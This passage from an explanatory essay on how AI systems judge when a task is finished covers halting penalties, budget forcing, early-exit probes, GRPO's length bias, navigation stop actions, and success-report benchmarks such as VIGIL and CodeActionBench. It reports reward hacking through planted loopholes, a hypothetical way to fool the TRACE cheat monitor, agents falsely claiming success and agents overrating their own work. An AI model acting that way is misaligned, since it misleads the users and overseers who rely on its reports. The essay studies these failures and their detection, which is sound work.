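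Graves also reports, in a footnote, that networks learned to get around a slightly different penalty. In that version, each halting value was the probability of stopping at that update, and the penalty applied to the *expected* number of updates. The networks set the first value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and then produced a high value at the update where they stopped. With 0.98 on the first update and 1 on the tenth, the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network makes all ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks made its numbers large enough to dominate the average. The broom in the cauldron example similarly avoided its effort penalty by building a helper, but here real networks learned the loophole through ordinary training.

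### Moving the end of the thinking

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and then a short answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) calls these two stages thinking and conclusion. A special token marks the boundary between them. The model has no separate halting unit and can choose this token at any point. Thinking ends when the model chooses the token or when the token budget runs out. Choosing the token amounts to a completion claim about the thinking. The software that runs the model can override the claim because it controls which tokens enter the text.

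Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled how long a model thinks with a method they call *budget forcing*. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Their grader judged only 53.6% of those solutions correct. They then inserted the end-of-thinking token to cut the model's thinking short, or blocked the token and added "Wait" to prolong it. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

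The figures below are percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| When the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stopped | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked twice, nothing added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Blocked twice, "Hmm" added | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Blocked twice, "Wait" added | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

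Blocking the token more often raised the AIME score to 56.7%, but the gains had flattened out by the sixth time, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more problems solved. The second row, where the model had to continue without an added word, is more informative. The model gained nothing on AIME and solved 14 fewer of the 500 MATH problems. If "Wait" helps, it is probably because it prompts the model to check its work, which also makes the reasoning longer.

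### Asking for a length

A user can also state a length in the prompt, but this didn't work well for Muennighoff and colleagues because their model couldn't reliably count its own tokens. It stayed within a stated token limit in only two of five test runs. When they instead limited the number of steps, with each step meant to be roughly 100 tokens, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about the same number of tokens overall. They describe this as the model learning to hack its way around the constraint.

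Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep to a length limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, rewarded a model both for answering correctly and for keeping to the length in its prompt. Users could then trade accuracy against computation by asking for more or fewer tokens. At least one developer has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes adding "Think for maximum N tokens" to each question, with N chosen from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. The developers trained the model for about 300 steps with a penalty for missing the target length, then for about 100 with a version that encouraged it to use fewer tokens where it could.

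A model trained this way costs less to run and is easier to plan around. However, a length target is still a budget, like the two minutes given to the robot with the cup. It controls when the thinking ends, but 4,096 tokens may be far more than one problem needs and too few for the next.

### Stopping when the answer looks settled

*Early exit* methods try to end a model's thinking once it has enough information to answer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces DEER, which looks for points where the model is about to change direction, often marked by a word such as "Wait". At each point, DEER makes the model write a trial answer and measures the model's confidence in it. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, DEER ends the thinking.

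Other methods measure confidence with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses a probe to estimate whether an intermediate answer is correct, and finds the estimates well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 90% are right about 90% of the time. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applied a probe to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. In one example, a question about what "New World Order" meant, the probe shows very high confidence in the answer from the first step, yet the model then writes that it needs to recall the term.

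A model can produce a lot of visible reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Stopping at that point would probably save less reasoning on hard mathematics, where the model has to work out the answer rather than pick it from a list.

The threshold determines how often a model stops too soon. In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on what happened when they forced a model to stop at words like "hmm" and "wait". They then set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a separate set of problems to keep the rate of premature stops below a level the user chooses. The guarantee applies only to problems drawn from the same source as that set, so a threshold set on school mathematics carries no guarantee for questions about contract law.

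All of these methods use a satisfaction signal, so a confident wrong answer will pass. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites a finding that even the best reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when they are wrong, and that their overconfidence grows as they reason longer. This would make confidence least reliable on long runs, where stopping early saves the most. The paper's remedy is to have the model assess whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, but this is another judgement by the same model. However, early exit doesn't train the model to raise its confidence, so it shouldn't cause the kind of collapse that rewarding self-certainty did.

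### Longer runs and worse answers

Some researchers use "overthinking" to mean wasted tokens, such as when a model writes pages about 2 + 3. Others mean extra reasoning that makes answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites both kinds of work, including a finding that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain of thought gets longer.

It is hard to show that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly until the thinking fitted under a cap, and accuracy fell as they raised the cap from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. On one question they inspected, the model went straight to the right approach under a low cap but backtracked a lot under a higher one. They suspect that short answers tend to come from runs that were on the right track from the start, while long ones come from runs that made mistakes and backtracked. If they are right, long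 reasoning is a sign of trouble rather than its cause, and making the same run a little longer with "Wait" can still help.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in two ways. In their *controlled* experiments, they asked each model for a set amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In their *natural* experiments, they let the model choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

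One task says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, and the models were almost always right with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, in both kinds of experiment. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural experiment. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

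Opus 4's smaller drop is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because the researchers controlled how much reasoning they requested. R1's drop is larger, but the researchers didn't control the length of its answers, so distraction may have made some of them both long and wrong. The same caution applies to a set of logic puzzles on which all three models did worse in longer runs when no length was requested. When Gema and colleagues did request a length, the results were mixed, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. They see this difference as a sign that models allocate their own reasoning badly, but it could also arise because harder runs are longer.

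The models' written reasoning partly shows what goes wrong. In a variant of the counting task, a question mentions a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models recognised the birthday paradox and began to apply its mathematics. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy here, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. In another task, Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

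Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out such failures, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. They also tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better on these tasks. Still, the results show that extra reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a long chain of thought doesn't show that a task is complete.

### A term that lengthened wrong answers

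DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes part of the growth to the formula for GRPO, the training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage *A* by the answer's length before adding up over tokens. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each change, the push on every token in answer *i* is

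$$\text{push per token} = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, as in the earlier voting example. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1.73 | +0.0173 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1.73 | +0.0017 |
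| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.0006 |

At the point where the short wrong answer stops and the long one continues, training discourages the stopping token with a push of 0.0058 and the continuing token with a push of only 0.0006. Both answers are equally wrong, but stopping is penalised about ten times as much, so the model learns to keep going when it is going to be wrong anyway. For right answers the effect reverses, and training favours the short one. The designers did not intend to reward length, and the reward for survival in the imitation learning methods was also unintended.

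Liu and colleagues' version, *Dr. GRPO*, divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the token budget, so that a token in a long wrong answer is penalized as much as one in a short wrong answer. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When they trained a small Qwen model with each version, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers on tests substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Answers still grew somewhat as the reward rose, so the faulty term can't explain all of the lengthening.

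A separate experiment points to the same cause. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a model trained on right and wrong answers with one trained only on right answers, using a simpler method with a similar division by length. The model trained on both wrote longer answers. The problem extends beyond GRPO, since Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO as a one-line fix when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

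Liu and colleagues also checked whether reflection was associated with more accurate answers. R1-Zero wrote phrases such as "wait" more often than the model it was trained from, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate than answers without them.

### Too little reasoning behind a right answer

Effort is more useful as evidence of how a model reached an answer that has already passed a check. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the task, so a model that cheats should need less reasoning than the problem requires.

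Counting tokens doesn't reveal cheating, because a cheating model can write a long and plausible derivation of an answer it already had. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way whether or not a model was cheating. Their method, TRACE, instead measures how early the reasoning becomes sufficient to earn the reward. It cuts the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records how often the answer is rewarded. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

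Suppose TRACE cuts the reasoning at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length and scores the run by the area under the curve of pass rate against reasoning length. A model that works out the answer might pass 0, 0, 20, 40 and 100% of the time, for a score of 0.275. A model that copies a leaked answer might pass 80% of the time with no reasoning and every time after that, for a score of 0.975. TRACE flags a run if its score is higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

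Wang and colleagues tested the method by training models in environments with deliberate loopholes. Some mathematics questions contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. In other runs, the verifier accepted any negative number, so models learned to solve the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. In programming tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed with the loophole and failed without it. When the loophole was a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one to see whether the model followed it.

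In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE detected cheating better than a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of it. Detection was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of cheats a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1, although the prompt had told the smaller model to disclose any use of the solution.

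These were simple loopholes planted by the researchers, and Wang and colleagues expect real ones to be subtler. One small model learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to cut. A more basic problem is that a model that isn't cheating can also reach the answer early. *Reasoning Theater* found this on MMLU, where it was useful because the model could stop sooner, but a high TRACE score on the same run would look like cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold using questions known to have no loopholes, but they haven't tried this.

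### Rewarding the appearance of effort

If cheating produces a high TRACE score, a designer might penalise high scores during training. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect models would learn to keep their scores low by showing the cheat only after the reasoning is complete. They point to earlier work in which models learned to hide their intentions after researchers included a monitor of the reasoning in the reward.

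An invented reward shows why. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 minus half its TRACE score:

| Run | Pass rate at the five cuts | TRACE score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 | 0.275 | 0.86 |
| Copies the leaked answer | 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.975 | 0.51 |
| Copies it, but answers wrongly if cut short | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

The penalty makes open copying worse than solving the problem, as the designer intended. But the third run gets the highest reward, because the model controls what it answers when cut short. The penalty would also penalize a model that honestly solves an easy problem quickly, which would teach it to delay its answer. Nobody knows whether training would find the third run's policy. Metoyer's agents show that a learner can miss the policy with the highest reward, but Graves's networks found a way to use ten updates while being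 penalized for about one.

The TRACE score can help a designer find the loophole when it is kept out of the reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which about a quarter of the questions leaked their answers, sorted its responses into two groups by TRACE score, and asked a second language model what distinguished the groups. The second model correctly identified the problem numbers. It did not find the leak when they sorted the responses by the judgement of the model that read the reasoning.

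## Robots and navigators that must say when they are done

When a robot stops in the wrong place, a simulator can measure how far it is from its goal, whereas somebody has to work out whether the answer is right when a language model ends its chain of thought too early. Navigation researchers can therefore record separately whether an agent reached its goal and whether it recognised that it had.

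### The stop action

If a simulator ends an episode as soon as the agent comes close enough to its target, an agent that wanders at random through a small flat will eventually pass the fridge and get credit for finding it. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended giving agents a special action for declaring that they have finished, and judging them at that moment, so that they get no credit for passing the target by accident. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) applied the same rule to finding an object of a given kind, such as a chair, so the agent must choose to stop near the object.

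One widely used test, R2R-CE, gives the agent written directions through a scanned building. The agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop. Its *success rate* is the share of runs in which it stops within 3 metres of the goal. Its *oracle success rate* is the share in which it comes within 3 metres at any point. The gap between the two is the share of runs in which the agent gets that close but doesn't stop there.

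However, the gap doesn't detect agents that stop too early, because they never get near the goal. Researchers can detect these with a third measurement, in which they replace the agent's stop decision with a perfect one and let the agent keep walking until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

| What the agent does | Success | Oracle success | Success with a perfect stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
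| Passes the goal and stops two rooms later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stops halfway along the right route | No | No | Yes, if it would have kept to the route |
| Takes a wrong turn and never gets near | No | No | No |

*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements for a small navigator with 2 billion parameters, tested on 1,839 routes through buildings it had never seen. One trained version had a success rate of 53.6% and an oracle success rate of 62.2%, which suggests that better stopping could add 8.6 points. With a perfect stop, the same navigator succeeded on 72.5% of routes, a gain of 18.9 points. Early stops account for most of the difference. The navigator stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 32.9% of runs, which was 71% of its failures.

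The navigator stops when an estimated probability passes a threshold. Across thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, the success rate varied by less than two percentage points, even though the estimate is fairly good at any single moment. Given one moment when the navigator should stop and one when it shouldn't, the estimate is higher for the first about 89% of the time. But a run contains many moments, and a single false alarm ends it. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% at each decision, independently, a navigator that needed 30 decisions to reach the goal would stop too early in 45% of runs.

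The stop decision also depends on remembering the route. When Karim and colleagues removed all eight earlier images from the navigator's memory, it never stopped.

### Out of steps at the goal

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, had the opposite problem. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested it on 50 R2R-CE routes, with a limit of 100 steps. The surrounding software chose which images the model saw and checked each request to stop, so every accepted stop depended on both the model and the software.

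| How the run ended | Within 3 m of the goal | Farther away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted stop | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Step limit | 8 | 21 | 29 |

The system's stops were usually right, and the three wrong ones were only 3.04, 3.37 and 4.07 metres from the goal. It was much worse at stopping when it should have. Of the 31 runs that came within 3 metres of the goal, 13 did not end with an accepted stop there. One run reached the step limit 0.68 metres from the goal while the model was still issuing forward commands.

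The reported success rate of 52% includes eight runs that happened to be at the goal when time ran out. The rule that Anderson and colleagues proposed counts only the 18 correct stops, which lowers the rate to 36%. Checking for completion, through reviews of progress and arrival, used 80.2% of all input tokens.

The short limit may explain some of the missing stops. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model 500 steps, let it decide when to stop, and counted only runs that ended with an explicit stop. On the 100 routes from which the earlier 50 came, the model succeeded 75.7% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 81.3% at the highest. The oracle success rates were 80.7% and 83.7%, so it rarely reached a goal without stopping there. The two set-ups also used different images and software, so we can't tell how much the extra steps helped.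 In some of the remaining failures, the model claimed to have arrived when it was somewhere else.

Some designers let the model request a stop but not carry it out. In *HarnessVLN* (Chen, Che and colleagues, 2026), the software accepts a request only if the evidence suggests that the robot has found the right target, is close enough to it and has completed the earlier parts of the task. After a rejection, the robot looks again, moves closer or goes back. But the software relies on the robot's own images, depth readings and records, so it could still accept a stop beside the wrong doorway if the robot had misidentified that doorway from the start.

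### Reports from a simulated house

A stop action signals only that the agent has finished. An agent asked whether the microwave is open can stop at the right moment and still give the wrong answer. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore built VIGIL, a test in which each run should end with a report of the result, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed".

VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight kinds of task. In the simplest tasks, the agent must click on a visible object, walk up to one, find one that is out of sight, or report whether something is open or switched on. The other tasks combine these skills. For example, the agent may have to find a cupboard and open it, or move an obstacle first. The agent sees one first-person image at a time and has a text record of its last 20 turns. It gets no signal of whether an action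 worked, because it could then write a correct report by repeating that signal. Each episode is limited to between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task.

At the end, a fixed rule compares the report with the true state of the house, which the agent can't see. Each run receives two scores:

$$W = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal holds at the end} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W = 1 \text{ and the final report is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

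The agent doesn't have to change anything in the house on the open-or-closed tasks, so *W* requires only that the object's state be observable at the end. The average of *W* over all episodes is the share of goals the agent reached, and the average of *B* is the share it both reached and correctly reported.

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached almost the same number of goals, with a *W* of 40.4% and 39.9%, but their *B* scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but filed no report in 201 of them and a wrong report in another 24. Doubao reached the goal in 404 episodes, and its report was missing or wrong in only 33 of them.

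InternVL lost the most on the easiest task, clicking on a visible object and then reporting success. It clicked on the right object in 79.2% of these episodes, but did so and correctly reported success in only 16.0%. The task can be done in two steps, and the limit is five. Across all tasks, most of InternVL's actions after reaching a goal were further attempts to move.

The table covers six of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a report of "success" was true.

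| Model | *W* | *B* | Goal reached, no report | Goal not reached, "success" reported | "Success" reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 of 577 | 225 of 423 | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 of 404 | 353 of 596 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 of 292 | 302 of 708 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 of 252 | 650 of 748 | 19% |
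| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 166 of 392 | 153 of 608 | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 of 399 | 49 of 601 | 68% |

The fourth column counts missed completions and the fifth counts premature ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reported success in most of the episodes where it had failed. InternVL rarely made this mistake, and its claims of success were about as reliable as those of Gemini, which had the highest *B*. A user who relies on a model's claims of success might therefore prefer InternVL to Doubao, although Doubao's *B* is more than twice as high.

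*B* does not reveal this because a run that misses its goal scores 0 whether the agent admits failure or falsely claims success. Chen and colleagues recalculated *B* as though every run had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though most of those reports would have been false. Training a model on *B* alone would therefore reward it for claiming success whenever it was in doubt.

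### Late reports and empty ones

When the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely correctly reported reaching a goal, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching it. Correct reports hardly ever came several steps late, as many would if a model were slow to notice success. Giving InternVL a few more steps would therefore probably not help much.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant. The model may have misjudged what it saw, or it may have reported success to end the episode, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

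Some false reports come from answering in the wrong format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model tuned for robots, scored 0% for *B* on the open-or-closed tasks because it answered "success" or "fail" where the rule required the object's state. Formatting errors similarly lowered models' mathematics scores in *Tulu 3*. GPT-5.4 filed false reports in 54.0% of all episodes, but only 302 of those roughly 540 reports were false claims of success. The others gave some other status that didn't match.

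Other models followed the format but got the answer wrong. In one episode, the agent starts in front of a closed microwave and has to report its state. Gemini and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", but Doubao reported "open" from the same starting view. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away to look for a microwave, then submitted a report that the rule also rejected.

Qwen3-VL-32B comes in two versions, one of which reasons before acting. The reasoning version reached fewer goals than the other (30.7% compared with 39.2%) but correctly reported more of them (26.4% compared with 18.9%). It failed to report only 21 of the 307 goals it reached. Chen and colleagues don't know which part of the reasoning caused the difference.

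The prompt warns the agent against claiming success just because a scene looks right, but the general pattern doesn't seem to depend on this wording. Removing the warning changed *B* by at most 4.8 points in 20 open-weight configurations. Repeated runs with the original prompt also gave similar results, but the closed models, including Gemini and Claude, were run only once each.

### Feedback about actions

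A robot that is stuck against a table may run out of steps before it has anything to report. To measure how much such difficulties contributed to the reporting problem, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two extra signals after each action, one for an object too far away to touch and one for an obstacle in the agent's path. Neither signal indicated whether the agent had reached the goal. The changes are in percentage points.

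| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | Runs without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini and Doubao reached more goals and reported nearly all of the extra ones, so their main difficulty had been reaching them. InternVL's blocked moves fell from about 12 per run to 7, but it was no more likely to file a report, so obstacles alone can't explain its failure to report.

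With the feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points and its average run grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8, but its *B* barely changed. The drop in false reports would matter to anyone relying on them, even if the model finished hardly any more of the work.

All of this took place in one simulator with one set of controls. Chen and colleagues also warn that requiring reports may reveal errors that a plain stop action would hide.

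### Claims about a robot's handiwork

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes honest admissions of failure in its results. Models control a simulated two-armed robot by calling its tools or writing short programs. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and opening a microwave. The model receives camera images, the robot's position and contact signals, but no depth readings or exact object positions. It is told to call `done` when it has finished or can't continue, and to state whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier, whose verdict the model never learns, then judges the attempt from the physical result or, in four tasks, from whether a required event occurred, such as pressing a bell.

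Lyu and colleagues tested nine configurations, each a model paired with a *harness*, the software that sends the model requests and carries out its tool calls. Each configuration attempted every task three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. An *overclaim* is a claim of success after a failed attempt, and an *underclaim* is a claim of failure after a successful one. The three best configurations made the following claims.

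| | GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 with the reference harness | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All attempts** | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Ended by calling `done` | 72 (96.0%) | 63 (84.0%) | 54 (72.0%) |
| Ended with a correct claim | 68 (90.7%) | 50 (66.7%) | 42 (56.0%) |
| **Successful attempts** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Correct claim of success | 54 (98.2%) | 36 (97.3%) | 30 (88.2%) |
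| Underclaim | 1 (1.8%) | 0 (0.0%) | 1 (2.9%) |
| No claim | 0 (0.0%) | 1 (2.7%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| **Failed attempts** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Correct claim of failure | 14 (70.0%) | 14 (36.8%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| Overclaim | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| No claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |

All three configurations nearly always recognised success when they had the chance to report it. They differed much more after failure. Astra with Codex CLI overclaimed in 15.0% of its failed attempts, Opus 5 with the reference harness in 34.2%, and Opus 5 with Claude Code in 26.8%.

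The last two figures make Opus look more honest with Claude Code because more of its failed attempts there hit the limits on tool calls or simulated time and so ended without a claim. Among failed attempts where Opus did make a claim, it overclaimed in 13 of 27 with the reference harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, about 48% each. Astra overclaimed in 3 of 17 such attempts. Astra ran only with Codex CLI, so its lower rate could come from the model, the harness or both.

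Forced endings were much more common in the other six configurations, which all used the reference harness.

| Model | Successful attempts | Correct claims | Overclaims | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 12 | 9 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 | 23 | 6 | 46 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 70 |

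Claude Sonnet 5 made only one overclaim, but it made only five claims in 75 attempts, so it is unknown what it would have claimed in the other 70. Across all nine configurations, 70.3% of failed attempts ended without a claim. Tool use also affected this, because a program that carries out several movements counts as a single call, so models that mostly called the tools one at a time reached the limit much sooner. Reserving a small allowance for one last report after the acting budget runs out would recover many of the missing judgements.

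Some overclaims may be disagreements about what counts as finished. The instructions don't include the verifier's thresholds. For instance, the verifier counts a microwave as open once the door reaches 60% of its range, so a model that opens the door halfway and claims success has overclaimed. Similarly, the navigator that stopped 3.04 metres from its goal failed a 3-metre test. Lyu and colleagues also found six attempts that met every intermediate requirement they tracked and failed only a final condition on the robot's gripper.

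Astra's result also comes from a small sample. Its 15% overclaim rate is three out of 20 failed attempts, and those 20 came from only ten tasks. Each task has one fixed scene, and nobody has yet repeated the test with new scenes or a physical robot.

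## Coding agents on jobs that last for hours

A coding agent is a language model with a harness that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. A small repair takes minutes, but building a whole application can take hours, and by then the model has read and written more text than fits in its *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can take as input. The window has to hold the model's instructions, the files it has opened and the record of its work. When the window fills up, the harness has to shorten the record or start a new session.

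Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares these sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported two ways its agents ended long jobs too early. Nearly all the evidence for both comes from Anthropic, which describes what happened but not how often.

### Two early endings

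*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that an agent starting a new session on a half-built project sometimes saw the earlier progress and declared the whole project finished. The existing code is a kind of effort signal because it shows how much work earlier sessions did, but it doesn't show what is missing. The user's original request may not show this either, if it is a single sentence that a half-built application seems to satisfy.

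The other early ending happened within a session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it believed was the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The space left in the window is also an effort signal, because it depends on how many tokens the agent has used, not on how many features work.

Sonnet 4.5 stopped itself before the budget ran out, whereas an ordinary budget stops a run from outside. In Gymnasium's terms, a full context window is a truncation, because the harness can continue the job in a new session, but the model behaved as if it were a termination. Some of this behaviour is sensible, since an agent about to lose its memory should leave the code in a working state, but it is a mistake to treat that state as the end of the job.

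Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that early wrap-up near the limit was "gone" when the company used the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had earlier made the slightly weaker claim that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Early wrap-up therefore isn't a fixed property of language models, and a remedy for one model can be useless for another.

### A list that starts as failing

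Anthropic had a first agent expand the user's request into a long list of features so that later sessions wouldn't declare the job finished too early. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 features. One was that a user could open a new chat, type a question and see an answer. Every feature started out marked "failing". The coding agents then worked on one feature at a time and could change the list only by marking a feature as passing.

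The list shows a new session what is missing, and it turns a vague request into a specific goal, which is to have no feature still marked "failing". It also changes the default, so that a feature nobody has looked at counts as unfinished instead of finished.

But the list doesn't check whether a feature works, and the agent that wrote the code also changes the marks. Anthropic's agents often marked a feature as done after running unit tests, which test one piece of code at a time, even though the feature didn't work for a user. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each of 200 features, the chance that every mark was right would be about 2%.

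Anthropic therefore had its agents test the application through a browser. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) identifies the tool as Puppeteer, which lets a program operate a web page as a user would. A function that sends a message can pass its unit test even if nobody has connected it to the "send" button, but clicking the button reveals the problem.

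### Clearing the window

When the context window fills up, the harness usually performs *compaction*, replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same session can continue. Sonnet 4.5 could still wrap up its work early after compaction, so Anthropic used *context resets* instead. The harness cleared the whole window, started a new agent, and gave it a written handover with the state of the work and the next steps.

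A reset removes the signal that was ending the job, because the new agent starts with an almost empty context window. Resetting uses extra tokens and takes more time, and the next agent loses anything left out of the handover. It can also lead to the other kind of early ending, because the new agent again finds a half-built project. An agent that needs resets therefore also needs something like the feature list.

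### A second agent to test the work

Neither remedy deals with an agent that overrates its own work. Agents that Anthropic asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In March 2026, the company described a harness that gives the evaluation to a separate agent.

A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then builds the application in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and an evaluator reviews the proposal. They revise it until they agree on a *sprint contract*, which defines "done" for that sprint. Because they agree before the generator writes any code, it can't later redefine the goal to match what it built.

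After the sprint, the evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, another browser tool, and tests the database and API endpoints. It grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of what went wrong.

One sprint's contract had 27 criteria for a game's level editor. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, describes two of the failures the evaluator found, both in features that could look finished to someone reading the code. A tool for filling rectangles placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag, although the code contained a function for filling the whole area. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server parsed "reorder" as a frame number.

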